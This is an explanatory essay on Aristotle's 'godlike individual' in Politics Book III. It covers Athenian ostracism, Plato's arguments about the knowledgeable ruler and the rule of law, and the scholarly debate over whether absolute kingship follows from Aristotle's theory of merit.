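# The godlike individual of surpassing virtue in Aristotle's Politics

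## Who should rule a Greek city: the question before Aristotle

The godlike individual is a hypothetical person in the third book of Aristotle's *Politics*, a treatise on government from the fourth century BC. This person's virtue and political ability exceed everyone else's beyond comparison, so the other citizens would wrong him by treating him as their equal. They can send him away, as Greek democracies did with their most powerful men, or obey him as king for life.

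### The city and its citizens

The Greek word *polis*, translated as "city" or "city-state", meant a town together with its countryside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Political Philosophy*, the Greeks did not think of the polis as something distinct from its active citizens, although people now think of the state that way. Aristotle's account is similar. He holds that a city exists for the sake of a good life, so its members have to care what sort of people their fellow citizens are. Walls are not enough to make a city, since one could build a wall around the whole Peloponnese. Trade and treaties are not enough either, since ten thousand carpenters, farmers and shoemakers who only exchanged goods and kept a defensive alliance would still lack a city.

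Aristotle defines a citizen as someone with the right to take part in deliberation or in judging cases. At Athens that meant attending the assembly or sitting on juries. Living in the city is not enough, and neither is the right to bring a lawsuit, which a foreigner might have under a treaty. Aristotle concedes that his definition suits democracies best. At Sparta and Carthage, where particular magistrates decided lawsuits, he counts as citizens those who can hold such offices.

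This left out most of the inhabitants of any Greek city. Slaves and resident foreigners had no share in office, and free women had only a passive kind of citizenship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* puts the citizens of Athens, the most democratic city in Greece, at no more than 15 percent of the population. Aristotle would also have excluded manual workers from citizenship in the best city, because he thought nobody could practise virtue while living a labourer's life. He came from Stagira in the north, where his father had been physician to the king of Macedon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998), he was himself a resident foreigner in Athens when he wrote, or at least worked on, the *Politics*.

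### Rule over equals

Aristotle thinks that different kinds of people call for different kinds of rule. A master rules his slaves for his own benefit, and looks after them only because he stops being a master if they die. The head of a household rules his wife and children for their good, much as a doctor treats patients for theirs. Political rule is over free and equal people, who take turns holding office and look after the others' interests while they hold it. A citizen learns to rule by first obeying, as a cavalry commander learns the job by serving under one. Aristotle complains that the men of his day had spoiled this arrangement by chasing office for its profits, like invalids who could stay healthy only while they held it.

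His defence of mastery rests on the claim that some people are slaves by nature and lack the capacity to deliberate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he offers no evidence for this. The contrast between the two kinds of rule nevertheless does a good deal of work in his theory of constitutions. A constitution, for Aristotle, is an arrangement of a city's offices, above all the highest. One person may hold supreme power, or a few, or the many, and they may use it for the common good or for their own. That gives six forms:

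| Who rules | For the common good (correct) | For the rulers' own good (deviant) |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| The many | Polity | Democracy |

Riesbeck argues in *Aristotle on Political Community* that the deviant forms are at fault because their rulers treat free people as a master treats slaves. Aristotle counts democracy as deviant because he means by it the rule of the poor in their own interest. He adds that the number of rulers is incidental. If the rich outnumbered the poor and governed because of their wealth, the city would still be an oligarchy. In a polity the many govern for everyone's benefit, and Aristotle gives the leading part to the men who bear arms, because he thinks military courage is the one excellence that large numbers of people can attain.

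Kingship is therefore one of the good constitutions. That does not settle who should have supreme power in a given city, and Aristotle finds a problem with every candidate he considers. The poor might vote themselves the property of the rich, and the rich might plunder the poor. If good men hold every office, everyone else goes without honour, since public offices are honours. If the one best man holds them all, even more people go without. Making the law supreme does not obviously help, because a law can favour the rich or the poor as easily as a ruler can.

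### Ostracism

Athens had a regular procedure for removing a citizen who stood too far above the rest. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a work attributed to Aristotle, the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism in the sixth of the ten prytanies, or periods, of the official year. Other ancient reports, which John Paul Adams has collected in translation for California State University, Northridge, describe what happened if the assembly agreed. Officials fenced off part of the marketplace and left ten entrances, one for each tribe. Each voter scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, and handed it in face down. The loser had ten days to settle his affairs and then stayed away for ten years. He kept his property and the income from it, and nobody had to charge him with an offence.

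The reports disagree about the figure of 6,000. Philochorus, a historian of Athens, wrote that the man with the most sherds was exiled only if at least 6,000 of them bore his name. In Plutarch's version, 6,000 was a quorum. The magistrates first counted all the sherds together, and if the total fell short, the vote was void. Modern accounts usually follow Plutarch. The difference is considerable, because under a quorum a man could be exiled by a small share of the vote. If 6,000 citizens divided their votes almost evenly among four men, little more than 1,500 sherds would be enough to exile one of them.

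The Athenians first used the procedure in 488/7 BC (their year ran from summer to summer), against Hipparchus son of Charmus, a relative of Pisistratus, the general and popular leader who had made himself tyrant in the previous century. *Political Thinking on Kingship in Democratic Athens* notes that the ancient sources disagree about when the law began; the *Athenian Constitution* credits it to the reformer Cleisthenes, some twenty years earlier. The voters removed friends of the tyrants for three years, then in the fourth turned to men who had no such connection but seemed too powerful.

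Aristides, whom people called "the Just", was ostracised in 483/2. Plutarch reports that his rival Themistocles had spread a rumour that Aristides, by settling so many disputes in private, had done away with the courts and was making himself a monarch without a bodyguard. Themistocles was himself ostracised about a dozen years later, and the general Cimon around 461, though the Athenians called Cimon home early when they needed someone to make peace with Sparta. Plutarch attributed ostracism to envy. Pollux, a lexicographer of the second century AD, even wrote that the ostracised man incurred reproach for his *arete*, the ordinary Greek word for virtue, and not for any crime. Both men wrote more than five centuries after Aristides and had a moral to draw, but Greeks evidently found it easy to imagine a city exiling someone for being too good.

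The last man ostracised, in about 417 BC, was Hyperbolus, a politician whom Philochorus thought unworthy of ostracism. According to Plutarch, the two men most likely to be exiled, Alcibiades and Nicias, had combined their followers against him, and this abuse so offended the people that they gave up the practice. They did not repeal the law, and the *Athenian Constitution* still lists the preliminary vote, in the present tense, among the assembly's yearly business. When Aristotle granted ostracism a certain political justice, it had exiled nobody for some eighty years.

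### Plato on the ruler above the law

The Athenians still feared one-man rule after they stopped using ostracism. They prayed against tyrants at their assemblies, and in 337/6, shortly before Aristotle returned to Athens, they passed another law against anyone who tried to set up a tyranny. Yet, as *Political Thinking on Kingship in Democratic Athens* points out, democratic Athens also seems to have been the first place in Greece where writers made a systematic case for kingship.

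The most ambitious of these writers was Plato, Aristotle's teacher. In his *Republic* he argued that cities would have no rest from their troubles until philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers, since only philosophers know what is good. In a later dialogue, the *Statesman*, he set the knowledgeable ruler directly against written law (293a–303b, translated by Harold Fowler, 1925). The speakers are a visitor and a young man who shares Socrates' name.

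The visitor treats ruling as a science, like medicine. A man is a doctor because he has medical knowledge and uses it for the patient's benefit. It makes no difference whether he is rich, whether he follows written rules, or whether the patient consents to being cut. By the same standard, the only true government is one whose rulers possess the knowledge of ruling. They may govern without laws and over unwilling subjects. They may even kill or banish citizens, provided they act justly and leave the city better than they found it. Hardly anyone could acquire this knowledge. When the visitor asks whether even fifty men in a city of a thousand could, the young man replies that such a city could not produce fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings.

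Young Socrates accepts everything except government without laws, so the visitor argues for it. A law lays down one rule for everybody, but people differ and circumstances keep changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has thought of something better. Lawmakers have to work like athletic trainers, who set a whole class the same exercises because they cannot attend to each body. The visitor also imagines a doctor who leaves written instructions for his patients while he is abroad, then comes home early to find that a change in the weather calls for different treatment. It would be absurd for the doctor to feel bound by his own notes. Most people would reply that a reformer must first persuade the city. The visitor answers that a patient whom a doctor forces into better treatment may have other complaints, but cannot say that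 the treatment was bad medicine.

All of this depends on the ruler having the knowledge, and Plato goes on to consider what happens when he does not. The visitor imagines citizens who have had enough of doctors who take bribes and captains who maroon their passengers. They let an assembly vote on the rules of medicine and navigation, choose practitioners by lot, put them on trial each year for departing from the rules, and prosecute anyone who inquires further. Fowler sees this last detail as an allusion to the trial of the older Socrates, Plato's teacher. Such a system would destroy the arts. But an official who broke the rules without knowledge, for profit or to please a friend, would do even more harm, because the rules at least embody long experience. So where no true ruler is available, the second-best course is to let nobody break the law. A tyrant claims the true ruler's freedom from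 law but has only desire and ignorance to guide him.

Plato has no doubt that real cities are in this second-best position. They do not produce a king whose superiority in body and mind is plain from birth, as beehives do. People also doubt that anyone could hold so much power without abusing it, though the visitor thinks they would welcome a man who could. So they come together and write laws.

The visitor then divides the rule of one, of a few and of the many according to whether the rulers keep to the laws, which yields six constitutions. Monarchy is the best of them when lawful and the worst when lawless. Democracy spreads power too thinly to do much good or harm, so it is the worst of the lawful forms and the best of the lawless ones. The rule of knowledge is a seventh constitution, which Plato separates from the others "as God is set apart from men". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy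 regards Aristotle's list of six as an adaptation of Plato's. Aristotle changed the test from obedience to law to service of the common good. This matters for the godlike individual because a king whom no law binds can now count as a correct king and no longer needs a seventh category.

In the *Laws*, his last work, Plato gave a darker reason for preferring law. An Athenian speaker explains (875a–d) that it is hard to see that politics must put the public interest before private interests, and that doing so benefits both. Even a man who fully understands this will not keep to it once he controls the city and answers to nobody, because his mortal nature will push him towards greed and pleasure. The *Statesman* stresses how rare the knowledge of ruling is, but here a ruler can have that knowledge and still go wrong. The Athenian nevertheless keeps the exception for someone fit for such power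 by nature and divine grace. If such a person ever arose, he would need no laws over him, since reason ought not to be subject to anything. But such a nature exists nowhere "except in small degree" (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), so people must make do with law.

Earlier in the dialogue, Plato has the same speaker make a similar point with a story. The god Cronos knew that no human being could control all human affairs without becoming proud and unjust. He therefore put daemons, a nobler and more divine race, in charge of the cities, just as people, rather than other oxen, are in charge of oxen.

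Aristotle inherited much of this. Rowe, in *Contemporary Politikoi and Other Sophists in Plato's Political Dialogues*, notes that both philosophers recognise a science of politics whose purpose is to make citizens as good as possible, and Aristotle returns to the example of the doctor when he weighs the best man against the best laws. But Plato mentions the perfect ruler mainly to explain why cities must do without him, whereas Aristotle supposes that such a man exists among people used to sharing office and asks what they should do with him.

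### Book III in the *Politics*

The godlike individual first appears in Book III, chapter 13 of the *Politics*, at 1284a3. Scholars cite Aristotle this way, by the page, column and line of Immanuel Bekker's Berlin edition of 1831. Book III sets out Aristotle's general theory of constitutions. It begins with the citizen, moves through the six forms of constitution and the rival claims to power, and ends with kingship. Its standard of good government comes from his ethics. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that the main business of politics is to give citizens a good character.

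Many scholars believe that the *Politics* consists of lecture notes, which would explain some abrupt turns and unkept promises, since Aristotle could have filled the gaps aloud. The order of the eight books is also in dispute, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Books IV to VI deal mostly with existing constitutions and how they survive or collapse, and Books VII and VIII describe the best city. Werner Jaeger thought that Aristotle wrote the parts at different times, at first staying close to Plato and later taking more interest in how actual cities worked. Carnes Lord and others hold that Aristotle meant Books VII and VIII to follow Book III directly. A reader would then go straight from the chapters on the absolute king to a best city in which all the citizens are virtuous, which makes the contrast between them sharper.

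## Politics III.13: the person like a god among men

Aristotle reaches the godlike individual by way of a theory about who deserves political office, which he works out in chapters 9 to 13 of Book III. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A city should distribute its offices in proportion to merit.
2. Merit is what someone contributes to the purpose of the city, which is a good life. Virtue and political ability contribute the most.
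3. Groups have merit as well as individuals, and many ordinary people acting together can have more of it than a few excellent ones.
4. There could nevertheless be someone whose virtue and political ability were beyond comparison with everyone else's.
5. The others would wrong this person by treating him as an equal, so he cannot be a citizen who takes his turn at ruling and obeying.
6. They must therefore either remove him or obey him.
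7. The best city cannot remove anyone for being virtuous.
8. In the best city, then, everyone should willingly obey him as king for life.

The argument defends ordinary citizens along the way but ends by giving all power to one man. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on what "beyond comparison" means and on whether a city really has so few options.

### Merit as contribution

Aristotle thinks that people already agree about the form of justice in distribution. Equals should get equal shares and unequals unequal ones. Keyt (1985), in *Distributive Justice in Aristotle's Ethics and Politics*, writes this as a proportion that holds between any two people, x and y:

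worth of x / worth of y = value of x's share / value of y's share

If Callias has twice the worth of Coriscus, he should get a share worth twice as much. In the *Politics*, the good being shared is mainly political authority.

Democrats and oligarchs disagree about how to measure worth. Democrats measure it by free birth, and since all citizens are equally free, they conclude that all should have equal shares. Oligarchs measure it by wealth. Aristotle thinks both sides mistake a person's standing in one respect for his standing in every respect, and that they do so because most people are bad judges in their own case.

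Aristotle tries to settle the matter by asking what a city is for. If men had come together only to make money, the oligarchs would be right that someone who put one mina (a sum of silver) into a fund of a hundred should not take out as much as the man who put in the other ninety-nine. But a city exists for a good life, so the people who contribute most to that should have a larger share than those who surpass them only in birth or riches (1281a4–8).

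In chapter 12, Aristotle explains why other advantages do not count. He uses an example from music to answer the proposal that superiority of any kind, even in height, should earn a man more power. The best flute should go to the best player, even if another player is far better born and more handsome, and even if birth and beauty are greater goods than skill on the flute, because neither improves the playing. He adds that if height could count against virtue, some amount of height would be worth as much as some amount of virtue, and every good would lie on a single scale, which he finds absurd. Claims to office must rest on things that a city is made of or needs: free birth and wealth, without which it could not exist, and justice and courage, without which it could not be run well.

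All of this depends on Aristotle's definition of a city, which Keyt points out is open to challenge. Some Greeks thought that a city was only an alliance for mutual protection. The sophist Lycophron called law a guarantee of people's rights against one another and did not expect it to make anyone good. Actual cities hardly fit Aristotle's definition either. Sparta aimed at conquest, and Carthage honoured wealth above virtue. According to Keyt, Aristotle did not know of a single city that met his own standard. He replied that such places had departed from nature, as a deformed animal has, and were cities only in a loose sense. This reply sits awkwardly with his claim elsewhere that whatever happens always or for the most part is natural. Anyone who sides with Lycophron has no reason to give the most virtuous man the largest share of power, let alone all of it.

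### The many together, and the one against them

In chapter 11, Aristotle applies the same standard to groups. He says that ordinary people, even if none of them is excellent individually, can together be better than the few best men, as a feast with many contributors can be better than a dinner one man pays for (1281a40–b10). Each has some portion of virtue and practical wisdom, and together they become like a single man with many feet, hands and senses. He thinks this is why crowds are good judges of music and poetry, since different people judge different parts and together they judge the whole.

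Scholars call this the summation argument. Keyt thinks the name is mistaken because an organised assembly may be worth more or less than the sum of its members, much as a complete set of coins is worth more to a collector than the same coins separately. Riesbeck agrees that the variety of the contributions is what counts. He argues against Daniela Cammack and Melissa Lane, who both think Aristotle is only comparing quantities. The poetry example supports Riesbeck. But Aristotle also says that the members of the assembly and the courts together own more property than the few men in high office, which supports Cammack and Lane because property simply adds up.

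Aristotle does not think the argument holds for every crowd, since some people, he says, are hardly different from animals. Where it does hold, it supports giving the people tasks they perform as a body, such as electing magistrates and examining their conduct. It does not support putting an ordinary man in high office by himself, where Aristotle expects him to make mistakes or cheat. He also considers the objection that only doctors can judge a doctor, and answers in part that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. For example, the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook.

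Lundgren (2011) holds in *People Power* that the arguments of Book III, taken together, help the democrats more than Aristotle's aristocratic leanings would suggest. The first half of chapter 13 gives this reading some support, because Aristotle turns each claim to rule against the people who make it. If the rich should rule because they are rich, then one man richer than all of them should rule the rest. The same goes for the man of the noblest birth, and for the most virtuous man in an aristocracy.

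The same objection applies to the many. If they should be supreme because they are superior to the few, then one person who was superior to everyone else should be supreme instead of them (1283b23–27). The Greek word for "superior", *kreitton*, often means "stronger", and Benjamin Jowett translated it that way. Keyt argues that it must cover superiority of any kind, since Aristotle has just based the claim of the many on their being stronger, richer and better. On that reading, the passage is the summation argument in reverse, with whoever outweighs all the others put together deserving more authority than all of them combined.

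At this point Aristotle seems to treat one-man rule as an absurd result. He concludes that none of the standards by which people claim to rule over everyone else is correct (1283b27–30), and Buekenhout (2019), in *Catching the Wren*, takes him to be reducing each standard to absurdity. Yet less than twenty lines later Aristotle describes a man who should rule everyone else. Buekenhout finds no smooth transition between the two passages. They are easier to reconcile if the absurdity lies in giving one man all the power because he is slightly superior, since the godlike individual's superiority is large.

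Riesbeck distinguishes two ways in which the many's claim to rule can fail. They may be too corrupt to govern, or they may be able to govern when someone else could do it far better. The godlike individual defeats their claim in the second way, which is harder to accept because it excludes people who would have governed well enough without him.

### A law unto himself (1284a3–17)

Just before he introduces this man, Aristotle defines a citizen under the best constitution as someone able and willing to rule and to obey, with a view to a life of virtue. He then considers the case of one person, or several but too few to make up a city, whose virtue is so outstanding that the virtue and political capacity of all the others is "not comparable" with his. The others can no longer regard him as part of the city, and they would do him an injustice if they thought him worthy of only an equal share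 when he is so unequal to them. Aristotle says such a person would probably be "like a god among human beings".

For Aristotle, great virtue creates a difficulty only when the people who have it are "too few to make up a city." If enough people had it, Keyt observes, they would presumably form an aristocracy and take turns in office, but the godlike individual has nobody to take turns with.

Aristotle describes the godlike man as superior in both virtue and political capacity. Buekenhout identifies this capacity with practical wisdom. Aristotle thinks nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, which would explain why he mentions only virtue when he returns to this man at the end of the chapter. Clifford Bates takes the capacity to be something vaguer, a natural gift for ruling. Scholars also disagree about whether "not comparable" means that the man outweighs everyone else combined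 or that he has a different kind of virtue altogether.

His exclusion from the city follows from the definition of a citizen. A citizen obeys when his turn comes, and nobody is in a position to give this man orders. Aristotle's concern is that the others would do him an injustice, rather than that he would threaten them.

For the same reason, he is outside the law. Aristotle says that legislation is for people who are equal in birth and capacity, and that there is no law for men like this, because "they are themselves a law". Anyone who tried to make laws for them would be ridiculous, and they would probably answer as the lions answered the hares in a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates. The hares made speeches in the assembly of the animals and demanded equality for all, and the lions replied, "where are your claws and teeth?" Aristotle leaves out the reply because he expects his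 audience to know it, but Vander Waerdt supplies it in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*.

The fable suits a strong man better than a virtuous one. The lions' claws and teeth give the hares reason to fear them, but no reason to expect them to govern in the hares' interest, as a correct constitution requires. The fable therefore shows why it would be futile to legislate for someone so superior, but his right to rule needs a different basis.

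### How much authority merit can earn

It might seem to come directly from the principle of proportion. An invented example shows that it does not. Imagine ten citizens who divide all political authority among themselves according to merit. Nine of them have a merit of 1, and the merit of the tenth varies:

| Merit of the tenth citizen | Merit of all ten | His share of authority | Share of each of the others |
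|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 39 | 76.9% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 309 | 97.1% | 0.3% |

If they divide authority by time, a man with a merit of 3 governs for three months of the year. With a merit of 30, he governs for a little over nine months, and each of the others governs for about nine days. However great his merit becomes, the others are still entitled to some time in office. A merit of 10 would already outweigh theirs combined and so satisfy the summation argument in reverse, but it would only entitle him to more than half the year.

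Keyt concludes that absolute kingship needs a stronger premise than democracy. The king's virtue and political ability must be superior to everyone else's, or there would be no reason to prefer him. They must also have no common measure with everyone else's, or the others would deserve a share, though perhaps a small one. Keyt explains that two things can lack a common measure and still have a definite ranking. For instance, Aristotle measures the goodness of knowledge and wealth by different standards but still holds that knowledge is better.

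This closes most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. If no ratio exists between his merit and theirs, the formula cannot determine how to divide authority, and it does not imply that the others should get nothing. That conclusion requires a further premise, that any amount of the higher merit cancels the claim of any amount of the lower. In Keyt's own formal version, the king's share should be incommensurably greater than the share of the rest, which seems to leave room for the others to hold something of a lower order, such as the minor magistracies.

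The size of the gap also depends on how a city distributes power. Keyt suggests that an oligarchy could have matched authority to wealth by giving richer men either more votes or longer terms of office. If the ten citizens used votes, a man with ten votes against the others' combined nine would win every time. If he had a longer term instead, the others would still have real power for part of the year. An unequal vote could therefore give a man absolute rule on the basis of a fairly modest superiority, but this is hardly what Aristotle has in mind when he compares the man to a god.

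### Ostracism and the field of corn

Aristotle next says that democratic cities use ostracism for this reason. They care about equality above everything, so they ostracize anyone who seems too powerful through wealth, many friends or some other source of political strength (1284a17–22). Aristotle does not list virtue among these sources. He has moved from a man whom the others cannot fairly treat as an equal to men whom they have cause to fear, and he does not return to virtue until the end of the chapter.

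Aristotle gives examples from myth and history of outstanding men being removed. The Argonauts left Heracles behind because their ship, the *Argo*, refused to carry a man so far above the rest of the crew. Thrasybulus, the tyrant of Miletus, sent a herald to ask Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, for advice. Periander said nothing, but cut off the tallest ears in a field of corn until the crop was level. The herald did not understand, but he described what he had seen, and Thrasybulus gathered that he should get rid of the leading men of his city.

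Aristotle says that opponents of tyranny were not altogether just in criticising Periander for this, since oligarchies and democracies have to do the same, and ostracism is one way of doing it. Great powers also do it to whole peoples. The Athenians humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos in breach of their treaties once they had a firm hold on their empire, and the Persian king repeatedly cut down the Medes, the Babylonians and others whose former greatness had made them proud.

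These examples could easily weaken the case for ostracism. If an Athenian vote serves the same purpose as a tyrant's purge, a reader might think worse of the vote. Aristotle answers that the problem arises under every constitution, including the correct ones. Deviant governments remove outstanding men to protect their own interests, but a government that seeks the common good may have to remove them too. Even a king can do this and remain on good terms with his city, if his rule benefits it.

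He then gives examples from the arts. A painter would not give a figure a disproportionate foot, however beautiful the foot was. A shipbuilder would not make the stern too large, and a chorus master would not admit a man who sang louder and more beautifully than the whole chorus.

This last example seems to conflict with the flute example in the previous chapter, where the best player receives the best instrument, because here the best singer has to leave. The two cases are consistent only if contribution to the performance decides both, since skill improves flute playing but one overpowering voice spoils a chorus. Extreme wealth or popularity may be like the voice, because it adds nothing to a good life in common and can unbalance a city. It is much harder to see how extreme virtue could be like that, since virtue is the contribution that counts most on Aristotle's own account. A chorus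 master might also keep the exceptional singer and ask the others to stop singing and listen.

*Love of Beauty in Aristotle's Politics* (2019) offers another way to read these comparisons. It proposes that Aristotle appeals to listeners who are sensitive to beauty in politics to persuade them that a measure is appropriate when it might not look ethically sound. This fits the example of the painter's foot particularly well. It also suggests that the example should not be given too much weight as an argument, since a sense of proportion can make people comfortable with an exile without showing that the exile is fair.

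Aristotle approves of ostracism only within limits. Where everyone acknowledges a man's superiority, the argument for it has "a kind of political justice". But a lawgiver would do better to arrange the constitution from the beginning so that it never needs such a remedy, and should use ostracism only if the need arises. Cities had instead ignored the good of their own constitutions and used ostracism as a weapon of faction, as in the case of Hyperbolus. Under a deviant constitution, ostracism is just from that constitution's own point of view, but plainly not just without qualification. *Individuality and collectivity in the polis* accordingly warns against reading the passage as a defence of tyranny, as it can seem to people who remember the totalitarian governments of the last century.

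His advice to lawgivers is also easier to apply to some advantages than to others. A city can limit the size of estates or the number of followers one man commands, but it can hardly try to stop its citizens from becoming too good, since its purpose is to make them good.

### Ruling over Zeus (1284b25–34)

So the difficulty returns under the best constitution. Aristotle does not object to the best city removing a man who has too much strength, wealth or popularity, but he asks what it should do with someone outstanding in virtue. He answers that surely nobody would say the city should expel him.

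Vander Waerdt explains why the best city is a special case. In other cities, a good citizen is good by the standard of the local constitution. A good citizen of an oligarchy serves its ends and need not be a good man. In the best city, the good citizen is also a good man, because the city exists to educate people in virtue. Exiling a man for having more virtue than anyone else would defeat that purpose. Vander Waerdt also holds that every other city could justly ostracise such a man, partly to preserve itself and partly for his sake, because he would suffer injustice if his inferiors ruled him. The text only partly supports this. Aristotle does say that the problem concerns all constitutions, but the men he describes cities as ostracising are rich, popular or influential, and he never says that an ordinary city should exile a supremely good man.

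The best city cannot rule over him either. That would be like people claiming to rule over Zeus and making him take turns in office with them. The only course left, which Aristotle considers natural, is for everyone to obey such a man gladly, so that men like him are kings in their cities for life. As Keyt notes, he has all the authority in the city and his subjects have none, just as under a tyranny, but unlike a tyrant he rules willing subjects and governs for their benefit.

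The comparison with Zeus vividly restates the claim that equal treatment would wrong the superior man. Nobody would want to deny the claim in this form, but the comparison adds no new reason to accept it. Aristotle also does not return here to his objection in chapter 10 that when the one best man holds every office, everyone else goes without honour. That objection should matter more in the best city than anywhere else, because the people who lose their share of office there are good men too.

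### Could the city do anything else?

Aristotle arrives at kingship by elimination, so his argument depends on whether he has considered every alternative. In chapter 17 he adds killing to the ways of removing the man, but the others still have three options: they can remove him, share office with him in turn, or obey him.

The citizens could also let him live in the city as a private person whom no law binds, while they went on governing themselves. This would avoid both exiling him and ruling over him, which Aristotle compares to ruling over Zeus. Aristotle could object that this gives no authority to the man who deserves the most, and that the city would waste his abilities. Both objections assume that office belongs to whoever can contribute most. Someone who believed that free people have a right to govern themselves, even if they do it less well, would probably rather exempt the man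 from the law than make him king.

He could also advise the others, who would keep their assembly. The Zeus comparison has little force against this, because an adviser whom the law does not bind is not a subject. But the assembly could reject his advice, and then the worse judgement would prevail. This would be a loss for the city, and again he would hold less authority than his merit deserves.

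Keyt raises a more serious alternative when he asks whether an assembly led by the godlike man might be at least comparable in worth to the godlike man alone. If groups can have merit, a group that includes him should have some too. Aristotle's remarks about food in chapter 11 lend this idea some support. He says that coarse food mixed with a little pure food can make the whole more wholesome than the small pure portion alone, and he offers this as a reason for letting ordinary people deliberate with their betters.

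Keyt thinks Aristotle would reject the proposal, since Aristotle considers it unnatural to ask such a man to submit to being ruled. But this is an objection to taking turns. A man who permanently led the assembly, and whom it could not overrule, would never have to obey anyone. To exclude this arrangement, Aristotle needs to claim that the other citizens would add nothing by taking part, which is a much stronger claim than that the man is incomparably better than they are. Riesbeck accepts that the argument seems to require a man who can manage the city better than any group, even one that includes him, and remarks that this standard is quite high. A man would not meet it if the city did even slightly better with others voting beside him than with him deciding alone.

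## Politics III.14–17: the best man or the best laws

Aristotle concludes that the best city should obey the godlike man as king for life, then asks whether a city does well to have a king at all. He suggests that kingship may benefit some and not others (1284b35–40). Riesbeck takes this to mean some cities and not others, rather than some groups within one city, since every constitution benefits somebody. On his reading, Aristotle is testing his own claim that kingship is a correct constitution. If kingship never served the common good, or another constitution always served it better, the claim would be false. Aristotle sorts kings into kinds in chapter 14, goes through the difficulties in chapters 15 and 16, and gives a verdict in chapter 17.

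### Five kinds of king

The kinds differ in how much the king controls, how he comes to power and whether law binds him:

| Kind | Where it existed | The king's power | How he gains it | Under law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalship for life | Sparta | Command on campaign, religious duties | Birth or election | Yes |
| Barbarian kingship | Non-Greek peoples, especially in Asia | Close to a tyrant's | Birth | Yes |
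| Elective dictatorship (*aisymneteia*) | Greek cities in the past | Close to a tyrant's | Election | Yes |
| Heroic kingship | The age of the heroes | War, sacrifices, lawsuits | Birth | Yes |
| Absolute kingship (*pambasileia*) | No example given | All common affairs | Not stated in chapter 14 | No |

A Spartan king could put people to death only on campaign. Aristotle illustrates this with Homer's Agamemnon, who bears abuse patiently in the assembly but threatens to kill any man who hangs back from battle.

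The barbarian king has a tyrant's powers, yet his people accept him. Aristotle explains this by claiming that non-Greeks are more slavish in character than Greeks. That claim is no better founded than his theory of natural slavery. He also gives an observable difference between a king and a tyrant: citizens guard a king, while a tyrant hires mercenaries to guard him against the citizens.

Some Greek cities had once elected a ruler with powers like these, either for life, for a number of years or until he had finished a particular task. The people of Mytilene chose Pittacus to lead them against a band of exiles. The poet Alcaeus, one of the exiles' leaders, complained in a drinking song that they had made a low-born man their tyrant.

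The first heroic kings earned their position by leading the people in war, teaching them crafts, gathering them into a community or winning land for them, and their descendants inherited the power. Later kings gave up some of it and the people took away more, until in some cities the king kept only the sacrifices.

Aristotle gives absolute kingship only a few lines. Under it, one man has authority over everything a city or nation holds in common, much as the head of a household does over the house. Buekenhout suggests that Aristotle can be so brief because he has already described the godlike man in chapter 13.

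Aristotle then thinks it is enough to examine the two extremes, because the three middle kinds give a king more power than he had at Sparta and less than an absolute king has (1285b33–37). He drops the Spartan king almost at once, since a city under any constitution could appoint a general for life, and whether it should do so belongs to a discussion of particular laws. In chapter 16 he adds two examples. Epidamnus put one man in charge of its whole administration, and Opus had a similar office with rather less power, but neither city's constitution was a kingship.

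Riesbeck explains this by the principle that the more the law limits a king, the more he resembles one official among others, and the less his position counts as a constitution of its own. Only the absolute king raises the question in its pure form. But most of the kings Aristotle describes ruled under law, and after setting them aside, he never directly compares the absolute king with a powerful king whom the law restrains. This omission is serious because several of the arguments that follow point towards some such compromise.

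### The doctor and the book

Aristotle opens the debate by asking whether it is better for a city to be ruled by the best man or the best laws (1286a7–9). People who favour kings argue that laws are only general and cannot prescribe what to do in each situation. They add that nobody would practise an art by following written rules. Even in Egypt, where rules governed medical treatment, a doctor could change the treatment after the fourth day, or earlier at his own risk. Plato had made much the same case for the knowledgeable ruler in the *Statesman*.

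Aristotle gives two answers. The first is that a ruler also needs the general principles that laws contain, because someone who judged every case afresh would not judge well. The second is that law is free of the passions that every human soul has. The king's supporters reply that a man will still deliberate better about particular cases.

Aristotle combines the two positions. The best man should make laws, and the laws should hold except where they go wrong. The Egyptian example already suggests this arrangement, since the rule the doctors followed also laid down when they could depart from it. The example therefore doesn't show that experts should work without rules. Both sides now agree that there will be laws and that they will sometimes fail, so the remaining question is whether one man or the whole body of citizens should decide the cases where they do.

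Chapter 16 returns to the king who acts entirely by his own will. Here the defenders of law go further, arguing from justice that people who are alike by nature must have the same worth and the same rights. Giving unequal people equal shares of office is as harmful as giving different bodies the same food and clothing, and giving equal people unequal shares is just as bad. Equals should therefore take turns ruling, which requires an order of succession, and such an order is already a law. So the law should rule rather than any one citizen, and even if it is better for certain men to govern, they should do so as its guardians and servants.

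The obvious objection to rule by law is that the law cannot settle some matters. Its defenders answer that a man could not settle them with certainty either. They add that the law trains officials for this purpose, leaves the remaining cases to their most just judgement, and lets them amend it when experience suggests something better. The defenders thus concede a good deal, since they accept human judgement wherever the law cannot decide, but they deny that this judgement has to belong to a single man who stands above the law.

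In the best-known passage of the debate (1287a28–32), Aristotle sets out the argument that to ask for law to rule is to ask for only god and intelligence to rule, whereas to ask for a man is to add a beast. Appetite is such a beast, and spirit, the part of the soul that feels anger, corrupts rulers, "even the best among them", while law is intelligence without desire.

Aristotle introduces the whole argument as something that some people think, though readers often quote these lines as his own view. Michael Pakaluk's translation in Aristotle's *Politics (Excerpts)* (2012) preserves this attribution with phrases such as "some people consider" and "they say". At the end of the chapter, the Greek attributes the arguments to people who dispute against kingship, although Jowett's English calls them only "the principal controversies relating to monarchy". In chapter 15, Aristotle similarly attributes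 the complaint that laws are too general, and a later promise about heirs, to the supporters of kings. He makes the case for the many largely in his own voice, since he has already defended it in chapter 11.

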